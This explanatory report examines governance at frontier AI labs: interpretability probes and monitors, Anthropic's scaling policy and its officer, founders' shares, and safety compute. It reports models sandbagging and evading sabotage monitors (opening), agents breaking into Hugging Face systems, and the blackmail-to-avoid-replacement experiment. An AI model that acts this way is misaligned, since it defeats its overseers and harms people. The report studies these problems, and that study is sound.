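In other tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection. The model could deliberately underperform without alerting monitors designed to catch this, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. A more sensitive monitor that read both reasoning and actions caught nearly all of the sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in unrelated text, so the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little written reasoning.

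OpenAI released Astra partly because its alignment results were better. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. As with the invented probe, fewer flags could mean better behaviour or a weaker monitor. Better behaviour probably explains most of the drop, because the serious flags are for visible actions, such as deleting data without permission, which a monitor can detect without reading the model's reasoning.

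OpenAI is now looking into activation monitoring as an alternative to chain-of-thought monitoring, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for stronger safeguards in the essay *An Alien Mind*. If companies come to rely on probes instead of the chain of thought, training on those probes will put more at risk than it does now.

### Keeping the test away from training

McGrath answers the test-set objection by proposing one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Goodfire would use tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, during training, where they have to run constantly. Developers need to test a model thoroughly only once, before release, so they can use slower methods, including AI agents that investigate its internals at length. McGrath calls all such solutions hypothetical for now. He also concedes that the most successful tools rely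 on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the two sets can be.

Separate tools would give less protection if the same people handled both. A researcher who built the test and also worked on post-training would know which signals it uses, and could unintentionally pass that knowledge into the model. Under a stricter arrangement, a team that does not train models would run the test and tell the trainers little more than whether a model passed. That would help keep a silent probe closer to 1.2% than to 7.6%.

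Such an arrangement would slow down repairs, because the people who best understood a fault could say little about it. It would also take extra staff and computing power to build two sets of tools. Developers could still train with signals that take little computing power, like Goodfire's, but they would have to give up the best ones. They could also lose work like that of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which found the sources of unwanted behaviors in Gemini by changing the training data. Nanda suggested that anyone at Google DeepMind who wanted to try training on a model's internals would talk to that same team.

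The test could still influence training indirectly. If a model fails and developers retrain it until it passes, they have selected for models that pass. OpenAI raised a similar concern in 2025 about fixing only the bugs that a monitor finds, though it had no evidence of harm. A company could limit how often it uses each test and keep some tests in reserve, but someone would need the authority to enforce the limit when a launch is late. At Anthropic in 2025, both sides answered to Jared Kaplan, so at that level the separation would have depended on his restraint.

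## Who approves a model, and what the approvers own

Jared Kaplan has been Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company can justify the risks of its models. Kaplan and Amodei each hold shares worth about $30 billion, whose value depends largely on how well the models sell. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also leave such decisions to senior people, but they have disclosed less about who decides and what those people own.

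### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The officer carries out the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary rules for judging and limiting catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer's duties include:

- proposing updates to the policy when needed
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
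- checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports that the company may have broken the policy
- making judgement calls about what the policy means and how it applies

The same person therefore helps write the rules, interprets them, applies them to models and hears complaints about breaches. Legal systems normally give those jobs to different people.

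The officer shares the biggest decisions with the chief executive. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether its assessment is adequate and whether the training or release plans that depend on it can go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board.

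Sam McCandlish held the post while he was chief technology officer, then handed it to Kaplan, the chief science officer, in October 2024. Kaplan still held it in April 2026 and probably still did at the end of that year, though Anthropic did not name the officer in the July policy.

Choosing a senior scientist has advantages. McCandlish and Kaplan understood the models, and colleagues would have found it hard to ignore either of them. A compliance manager might know less and lose more arguments. But a senior scientist also has to judge work he is responsible for.

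The policy's threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on that judgement. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons probably related to automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the speed, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year. The company compares current progress with the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

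According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the evaluator METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. That sounds close to the threshold, but the estimate covers only certain kinds of task and compares them with a year in which AI was already helping. Under the policy, the chief executive and the RSO decide whether the difference matters. If they decide that a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic takes on stricter duties, including some promises to delay its work. Kaplan knows better than almost anyone how much of the speed-up is due to AI, but he also leads the research that a delay would hold up.

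Anthropic has changed the definition of the threshold. In July it clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate, and the threshold is meant to catch acceleration. The distinction is sensible, but the chief executive and the RSO, whom the threshold is meant to constrain, also propose changes to the policy.

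### Checks on the officer

| Decision | Who makes it | Who else has a role |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a Risk Report is adequate, and which plans can go ahead | Chief executive and RSO | Board and Trust hear afterwards |
| The same, when the case rests heavily on competitors' models being risky too | Chief executive and RSO | Board and Trust must both approve |
| What the policy means in an unclear case | RSO | Nobody specified |
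| Whether to change the policy | Board | Chief executive and RSO propose; Board consults the Trust |
| What to do about a reported breach | The company, after an investigation | Board gets quarterly updates |

The strongest check covers cases where Anthropic accepts that a model is dangerous but argues that releasing it adds little danger, because other companies' models already pose the same risks. If that argument plays a major role, the Board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role is major, but it is probably the officer, since the officer makes the judgement calls on interpretation.

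Staff can report a possible breach anonymously. They can choose who receives the report, and at least one of the available recipients must be an executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one must be a board member. Anthropic also promises to protect complainants from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

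These channels are most useful when someone has broken a rule. An employee who thinks Kaplan and Amodei followed every rule but weighed the evidence badly can criticise the draft Risk Report, but has no breach to report. An executive who doesn't answer to the RSO presumably answers to the chief executive, who approves models jointly with the RSO.

Fewer employees are also in a position to criticize the full Risk Report. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share it with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now promises the full report to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the information is very sensitive and its workforce is growing quickly.

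Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to supply the accountability that company law doesn't. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. But the form does not make directors answerable to the public or give them any incentive to serve it, as Anthropic notes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Trust has places for five trustees, with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. It holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing but carries the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. Under the 2023 design described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the number of directors the Trust could elect was to rise gradually. It now elects four of the seven.

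In April 2026, the Trust gained the right to regular briefings and to order an outside review of a Risk Report. It still has no vote on ordinary model approvals. It could replace directors who tolerated bad decisions, and the new board majority could replace the chief executive, but that would take far longer than launching a model.

When Anthropic filed to go public, the members of its board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither builds models, which separates the committee from the research staff. But Liddell bought Anthropic shares at the offer price on 20 November, the day after they began trading, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. Investors usually like directors to own shares because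 it makes them care about the price, but that is a problem for a director who oversees safety.

### The pledge to pause

The best test of these arrangements so far is the rewrite of the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were levels of model ability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with two lists: safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other companies do, and stronger measures that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" on its own.

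Anthropic (2026) explained in a post about the change that the thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. For example, its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was too unclear to persuade many people.

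Anthropic also argued that it might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models on its own. The research organisation RAND had described a level of security that could stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model's weights, and judged it "currently not possible". Under the old pledge, a requirement like that could have forced Anthropic to stop indefinitely while its competitors carried on. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that this could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

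Under the current rules, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust. If the procedure was the same in February, Amodei and Kaplan proposed the rewrite, and Kaplan presumably shares the reasons given in the post.

One objection is that Anthropic kept the promise while it was easy to keep and dropped it when it might have become difficult. The policy's change log gives this some support. In October 2024, just after finishing a full round of testing three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model.

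Anthropic had a plausible reason each time. It found that the short interval made teams rush their tests, and it thought that the dangers ASL-3 addressed came mainly from large numbers of users rather than from theft by a few employees. It has also tightened the policy, adding thresholds in March 2025 and giving the Trust more power in April 2026. In February it could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose and changed the policy openly instead. But the requirements became easier at about the time the company had to meet them, and the people who proposed the changes had an interest in the outcome.

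After the rewrite, some readers thought the policy was unclear about pausing. In an April list of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) replied that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, and it added a statement to that effect to version 3.1. This is accurate, but every company is free to pause. The old pledge was valuable because outsiders could cite it if Anthropic continued development instead of pausing.

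Some promises to delay survive in an appendix, but only for models that have crossed the threshold for automated research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is handling the risk well | To delay until its own safeguards match theirs |
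| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay would apply if Anthropic had no clear lead and at least one competitor was careless about the risk. Yet this is roughly the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite, and the one in which commercial pressure to continue would be strongest.

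On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining of its next model from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by then. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and moved technical staff to safety, security and alignment. It will now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help with research on later ones.

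The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a rule forcing it to. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay also weakens the February argument a little. If a company can stop for six weeks on its own without making the world less safe, it could presumably promise in advance to do so in certain circumstances. Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development unworkable and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded AI could not be built safely.

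Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model may have other explanations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the decision came as the company faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Anthropic will judge in January whether it has made enough progress.

### Who decides at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

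AI agents now do much of OpenAI's research, so the company has stressed that humans make these decisions. Fortune (2026) quotes a September company post saying that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", but the post does not specify which people.

OpenAI's equivalent of the RSP is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence about a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI separates advice from approval more clearly than Anthropic, whose RSO both oversees the assessment and helps approve the result. But OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the advisers, and outsiders might not find out.

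Google DeepMind spreads the decisions among several internal councils instead of giving them to one officer. In 2025 one council covered the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, led it. His position resembled Kaplan's, although a council makes it harder for one person to approve a model alone and for outsiders to tell who was responsible.

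Anthropic has therefore published more about its procedure than the other two, including the parts that look bad. Critics can find the gap in its promises to delay because those promises are public.

### What OpenAI's chief scientist wrote

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that the industry was close to the limit of what it could responsibly do. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to do the task it has been given. Value alignment is whether it holds to principles such as honesty when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when someone is trying to mislead it. Pachocki thinks value alignment matters more in the long run, because more capable models will face situations less and less like those in their training.

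He describes two main ways of training for alignment, each with a serious weakness. A company can reward a model during reinforcement learning for following written principles. This works well on average, but it depends on training having covered the right situations. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July kept to a limit against manipulating people but ignored other limits. A company can instead rely on examples of good behaviour in the text a model first learned from. That behaviour can wear away when later training pushes the model towards very hard goals. The model's reasoning may still sound principled while it bends the principles to suit its goal.

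Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, and writes that OpenAI will hold off on further scaling on its own if needed. He also wants governments or other outside bodies to turn policies like the RSP into mandatory standards.

This is persuasive partly because it goes against OpenAI's commercial interest. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on LessWrong, welcomed the essay's frankness. But Pachocki writes that OpenAI is focusing its research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He also writes that he doesn't think the research community should greatly speed up this work. His position is much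 like Anthropic's in February, since both companies think everyone should slow down but that they can't risk falling behind.

He also argues for continuing quickly because people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend computer systems against hostile AI. The argument may be right, and he warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness. But in the essay he gives no threshold at which OpenAI would stop and doesn't say who would decide that it should. Anthropic's remaining promises are narrow but more specific.

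Three weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That is good evidence that researchers' objections can reach the people who approve models at OpenAI, though the company doesn't explain how.

### What Anthropic's founders own

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50. They fell as low as $73.85 the following week and closed at $126.00 on 4 December, according to the German investors' article *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

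Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's holding on 30 September, from the revised version of the prospectus that Anthropic first published in October. Kaplan's stake at the December price was therefore worth

242,351,170 × $126.00 ≈ $30.5 billion

The other founders have almost the same amount.

| Founder | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 245,259,100 | $20.4 billion | $30.9 billion |
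| Tom Brown | 244,173,040 | $20.3 billion | $30.8 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | 243,383,850 | $20.2 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Chris Olah | 242,882,420 | $20.2 billion | $30.6 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | 242,351,170 | $20.1 billion | $30.5 billion |
| Jack Clark | 242,271,840 | $20.1 billion | $30.5 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | 241,408,940 | $20.0 billion | $30.4 billion |

The figures are approximate because they include some share options and some shares that founders have not yet received. Dario Amodei's total also includes shares subject to voting proxies, which may be why Mint, citing the October filing, reported only 240.6 million for him.

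At $126 a share, a 1% fall in the price would cost Kaplan about $305 million on paper. Most people would find it hard to ignore that when deciding whether to postpone a model. But the founders must wait up to a year before selling, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so they can't act on short-term movements. This gives them a reason to care about how the company is doing in late 2027, and a serious accident before then could hurt the price far more than a delay.

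On the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, which added about $3.5 billion to Kaplan's stake. Investors may have seen the delay as a sign of strength, but they also learned that day that Anthropic would join major share indexes, which obliges some funds to buy its shares, and an analyst forecast strong growth. One day's rise shows very little about how investors would respond if Anthropic cancelled a model or stopped training for a year.

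Anthropic's finances also put pressure on the approvers, regardless of what they own. The company has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that is due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, which over a year would come to slightly less than the $69.8 billion due. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised a great deal more. That should get it through a short pause, but a long one would be much harder to afford.

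Unlike Kaplan, Olah does not approve models, but his field supplies evidence to those who do, since Anthropic has promised to use mechanistic interpretability in its alignment assessments. If his team found something alarming inside a new Claude model, reporting it could reduce the value of his shares by billions. His long record in the field suggests that he would report it, but outsiders have no way of checking.

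### Giving the shares away, and keeping the votes

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. At the December price, Kaplan would keep about $6.1 billion and give away about $24.4 billion. A 1% fall in the share price would then cost him about $61 million and his chosen causes about $244 million.

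The pledge greatly reduces what a founder stands to gain personally. But the share price still matters to founders who care about the causes, because a higher price means more money for them to give. The pledge might make the conflict of interest harder to notice, since holding out for a higher price to help a charity doesn't feel greedy. The founders also still hold the shares, so for now the pledge depends on their keeping their word.

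The founders control much more of the company than they own. Together they own about 10% of the shares, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). But a company they created, Founder LLC, holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The founders decide how to use that share by majority vote, with one vote each, so Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah each have as much say as Dario Amodei.

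The argument for this arrangement is that it protects the company's mission from investors. The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that their decisions may conflict with shareholders' financial interests. Ordinary shareholders couldn't force Anthropic to release a model early, or remove the chief executive for refusing to. That makes it easier for Amodei to keep the promise he made on the day of the listing, that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

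Founders with that much power can also ignore good advice. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, whose leaders resisted shareholders' demands on social issues for years. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. Unlike Meta, Anthropic has the Trust, which chooses most of the board. Still, if Anthropic's founders began to put growth before safety, their control would protect that choice too.

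The argument also supports the founders' votes much better than their wealth. The Class F share has no financial value, and UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the votes do not depend on how much of the company the founders own. They could give away most of their other shares when the waiting period ends and keep the same control of the company. A large stake might help keep them at Anthropic, but a much smaller one probably would too.

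The other companies are harder to compare. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so it has published no equivalent table of what Pachocki and its other leaders own. Google DeepMind's staff work for Alphabet, which earns most of its money from other products, so the success of one Gemini model probably affects their wealth less. Alphabet also has a financial interest in Claude through its stake in Anthropic, which was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price.

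## Which research gets computing power, and what is published and said

A safety researcher at a frontier AI company can do little without the employer's chips, and usually needs permission to publish a result or discuss it with outsiders. The company can therefore shape safety research without telling anyone what to conclude, for example by turning down a request for computing power or dismissing a researcher who shares too much. Such decisions can also have ordinary explanations, so outsiders learn most when a company has committed to a specific number.

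### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out by mid-2027 how to align superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people. Leike told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that OpenAI had committed 20% of "the compute secured so far" to the effort.

The team needed so much computing power because it meant to hand most of its work to AI. It planned to build a model roughly as good at alignment research as a person, check that the model could be trusted, and then run it on a large scale. Adding more AI researchers would then require only more chips. Leike also thought that if AI sped up alignment and capabilities work equally, alignment would gain more, because so few people worked on it.

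Training a model to be safer can make it less capable, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. A chatbot with a high alignment tax would struggle against its rivals. He expected the automated researcher to avoid this commercial pressure, because a model that worked only inside OpenAI would have no rivals and could be somewhat less capable. The team, however, had to compete for chips with projects that brought in money.

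OpenAI's Superalignment team seems to have lost the competition for computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited people familiar with the team's work who said it never received what OpenAI had promised. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its budget never came close to 20%. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which would be at most a tenth of the promise. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly that it had been "struggling for compute", which supports their account.

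The promise was also vague. One source said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. It also covered only the computing power "secured so far", and AI companies keep buying chips. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing power, plans to use 25 of them in each of the next four years, and gives a safety team a fifth, or 5 units a year. If the company buys more chips and its total use doubles every year, the team's share falls from 20% in the first year to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. A company could keep such a promise while the team became a very small part of its research, though the reported figures indicate that OpenAI didn't keep it even on this reading.

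OpenAI shut the team down in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. This can be sensible, because safety researchers who work alongside model builders may influence the product more than a separate team would. But it also left outsiders without a budget to ask about.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6% of the computing power that went into its AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. The figure comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the research AI does and how well the company can oversee its AI agents. Anthropic released it on 17 September, days after Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the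 speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that computing power is among the easiest inputs to verify, which would make it useful for policing such a slowdown.

Press reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that safety's share rose to 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) give the same interpretation. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used 12% of the company's research computing power, which would not measure safety's share. The first interpretation is probably right, because Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* also describes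 a safety share of 6% to 12% depending on the type of research, and the EconoTimes article came out five weeks after the others.

If the 12% is a safety share, AI-driven research can't have used more than half of the research computing power. If it had used 60%, its safety work alone would have been 7.2% of the total, more than the 6% Anthropic reported for all research. If it used a quarter, only 4% of the remaining computing power went to safety.

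It is unclear why AI-driven research leans further towards safety. Safety researchers may have been quicker to hand experiments to Claude, or the experiments that use the most computing power may be capabilities projects that people still lead, which would lower the AI-driven share of non-safety research.

Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% are not directly comparable. OpenAI promised 20% of all the computing power it had secured, some of which ran ChatGPT for customers, while Anthropic's 6% is a share of only its research and development computing. Anthropic's figure also covers a single week, and a safety team's share might be larger in a quiet week than in the month before a launch. Business Today also reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, so the share of research staff who work on safety would be useful to know too.

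Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly and wants other companies to do the same, though it acknowledges there is no standard method. The closest figure for OpenAI is the reported 1–2%, which covers one team up to 2024 and excludes safety work elsewhere in the company. There seems to be no public figure for Google DeepMind.

### What counts as safety work

Anthropic calls its estimates conservative because it counted computing power as capabilities work when it advanced safety and capabilities equally. This rule matters because much of the work on frontier models, such as teaching agents to resist prompt injection, serves both.

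A hypothetical company uses 100 units of computing power on research, with 6 going to pure safety work, 84 to pure capabilities work, and 10 to work that serves both equally.

| How the company counts the 10 mixed units | Safety share | Capabilities share |
|---|---|---|
| All as capabilities work (Anthropic's rule) | 6% | 94% |
| Half as each | 11% | 89% |
| All as safety research | 16% | 84% |

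The company does the same research in every row, but its safety share is nearly three times as large under the most generous counting rule as under the strictest. So a company that reported 16% might care no more about safety than one that reported 6%. Anyone comparing companies would need to know how each one counts safety research.

The capabilities share changes much less, from 94% to 84%, so the choice of rule matters less if the aim is to limit capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026) have that aim in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which proposes a definition that governments or companies could use to cap the computing power spent on making models more capable. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work, since a company under a cap would have a strong incentive to relabel its projects.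 They don't worry much about work that uses little computing power.

Westover and Sheffield note that the simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Nobody could cheat it, but it would limit safety research, so they exempt some narrow kinds of safety work and product development. They would drop these exemptions if officials found them too hard to judge.

Anthropic's rule has similar advantages. Under it, the company can't raise its published figure by describing ordinary product work as safety, and mixed projects don't count towards the figure, so a manager who wanted a higher one would have to fund research that mainly serves safety. But at present Anthropic's own staff decide whether a project serves both aims equally or leans slightly towards safety. In the invented company, if they decided that half of the mixed work leaned towards safety, the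 share would rise from 6% to 11% with no change in how the computing power was used. Anthropic intends to let embedded evaluators check the figures.

### What the companies choose to study

Safety research on some subjects also improves the product, so it matters which subjects a company funds as well as how much research it funds. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the best count of the safety research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers searched the companies' websites and a large public archive of research papers, including archive papers only if the first author worked at one of the companies. They read titles and abstracts, put each paper in the single category that fitted best, and used a language model to check their choices. The final set contained 80 papers.

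| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Making better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Reliability on unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Designs that are safe from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% |
| Models that misbehave on purpose, for study | 1 | 1% |
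| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

The largest category also has the clearest commercial value. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, and it turned out to make chatbots much more helpful. Besides usefulness, Delaney and colleagues considered two other incentives, a company's reputation and the need to comply with regulation. They concluded that companies had little reason to do more research on misbehaving models, interacting AI systems or new designs, and that these subjects might progress slowly without help from governments, charities or universities.

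A purely commercial explanation fits interpretability less well, because people in the field still dispute whether companies favour it because it helps with capabilities. Another explanation for its large share is that interpretability papers are easy to publish, since they rarely help anyone attack a model, whereas a paper on defeating a company's safeguards might. If companies also keep commercially useful safety research to themselves, the 39% may be too low.

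The survey included only 80 papers, so a few more would change the smaller percentages a lot. Delaney and colleagues also corrected an early version after faulty code left out some relevant papers. The survey is now mostly useful as history, and some of the gaps it found have narrowed. It found no papers on controlling models that may be misaligned, but this is now part of daily operations at Anthropic. By August 2026, the company had a monitor that screened every action of the AI agents on its main internal platform before they carried it out. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time, and the monitor blocked roughly one decision in 47,000. Anthropic now depends on agents for much of its research, so it has a strong business reason to keep them under control.

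Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared companies with universities in a larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. In most of the analysis, they split credit for a paper among its authors' institutions.

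Companies produced 383 of the safety papers and universities 795, but safety made up a slightly larger share of the companies' research, roughly one paper in six compared with one in eight at the universities. Corporate papers were also cited more often. By this broad definition of safety, companies do not neglect the subject and leave it to universities.

The companies focused more and more on aligning and testing models before release. Almost all research on bias and ethics, which some of the companies used to publish, now came from academics. Strauss and colleagues think business incentives are shaping these choices. A company that studies how its chatbot misleads customers may produce evidence for a lawsuit, while laboratory research on alignment carries little of that risk.

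One study found that only 4% of corporate safety papers dealt with high-stakes problems in everyday use, such as medical and financial advice, persuasion and hallucinations. Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation, because the share at universities was only 6%, and universities have no chatbots to protect. Another likely reason is that academics can't see how people use commercial models, because the companies hold the logs. If so, companies' interests still shape the research, but through control of the data rather than pressure on their own staff.

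The 4% figure may also be too low. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords, which would miss a paper that mentioned medicine only in passing. They also excluded system cards, where companies report many of their tests for problems such as hallucination.

### An experiment meant for policymakers

Some research serves a company's political aims rather than its products. In 2025 Anthropic tested models in a fictional company, where a model reading the office email learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude and models from other developers often threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. The researchers had built the scenario so that the model had few other ways to avoid being replaced. A member of Anthropic's alignment science team later told The New Yorker that the point was to have results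 to describe to policymakers that were vivid enough to make the risk feel real to people who had never thought about it.

This doesn't make the result false, and other researchers can run the same kind of test on their own models, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did with Gemini. Scientists in many fields also choose demonstrations that the public will understand. Although a scenario designed to produce a vivid example can show that models are capable of blackmail, it can't show how often they would try it in ordinary use, which is what policymakers most need to know.

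The experiment also went against a forecast by Delaney and colleagues. They had listed studies of misbehaving models among the subjects that companies had little reason to pursue, since such work doesn't improve products and can look bad. They deliberately left companies' values out of their analysis, and those may have mattered here. Amodei has called for government regulation of AI, and alarming results help make the case for it. Critics can reasonably see self-interest in that, as in any research that supports a company's position. The researcher was frank about the purpose, so readers can at least take it into account.

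### Researchers who left

Staff who disagree with their employer's priorities can resign, and several have publicly explained why they did. Leike's case is the most informative. When he left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He was not a neutral witness, since he soon joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, but Kahn's sources confirmed his specific complaint about chips within days.

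According to Goldman and Kahn (2024), he also told his former colleagues that they could change the company's culture and that he was counting on them. Many of the people most likely to change it were leaving too. Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for allegedly leaking information. By August, Fortune (2024) listed among the departures Jeffrey Wu, who had managed the core researchers on OpenAI's sparse autoencoder paper, and John Schulman, a co-founder who went to Anthropic.

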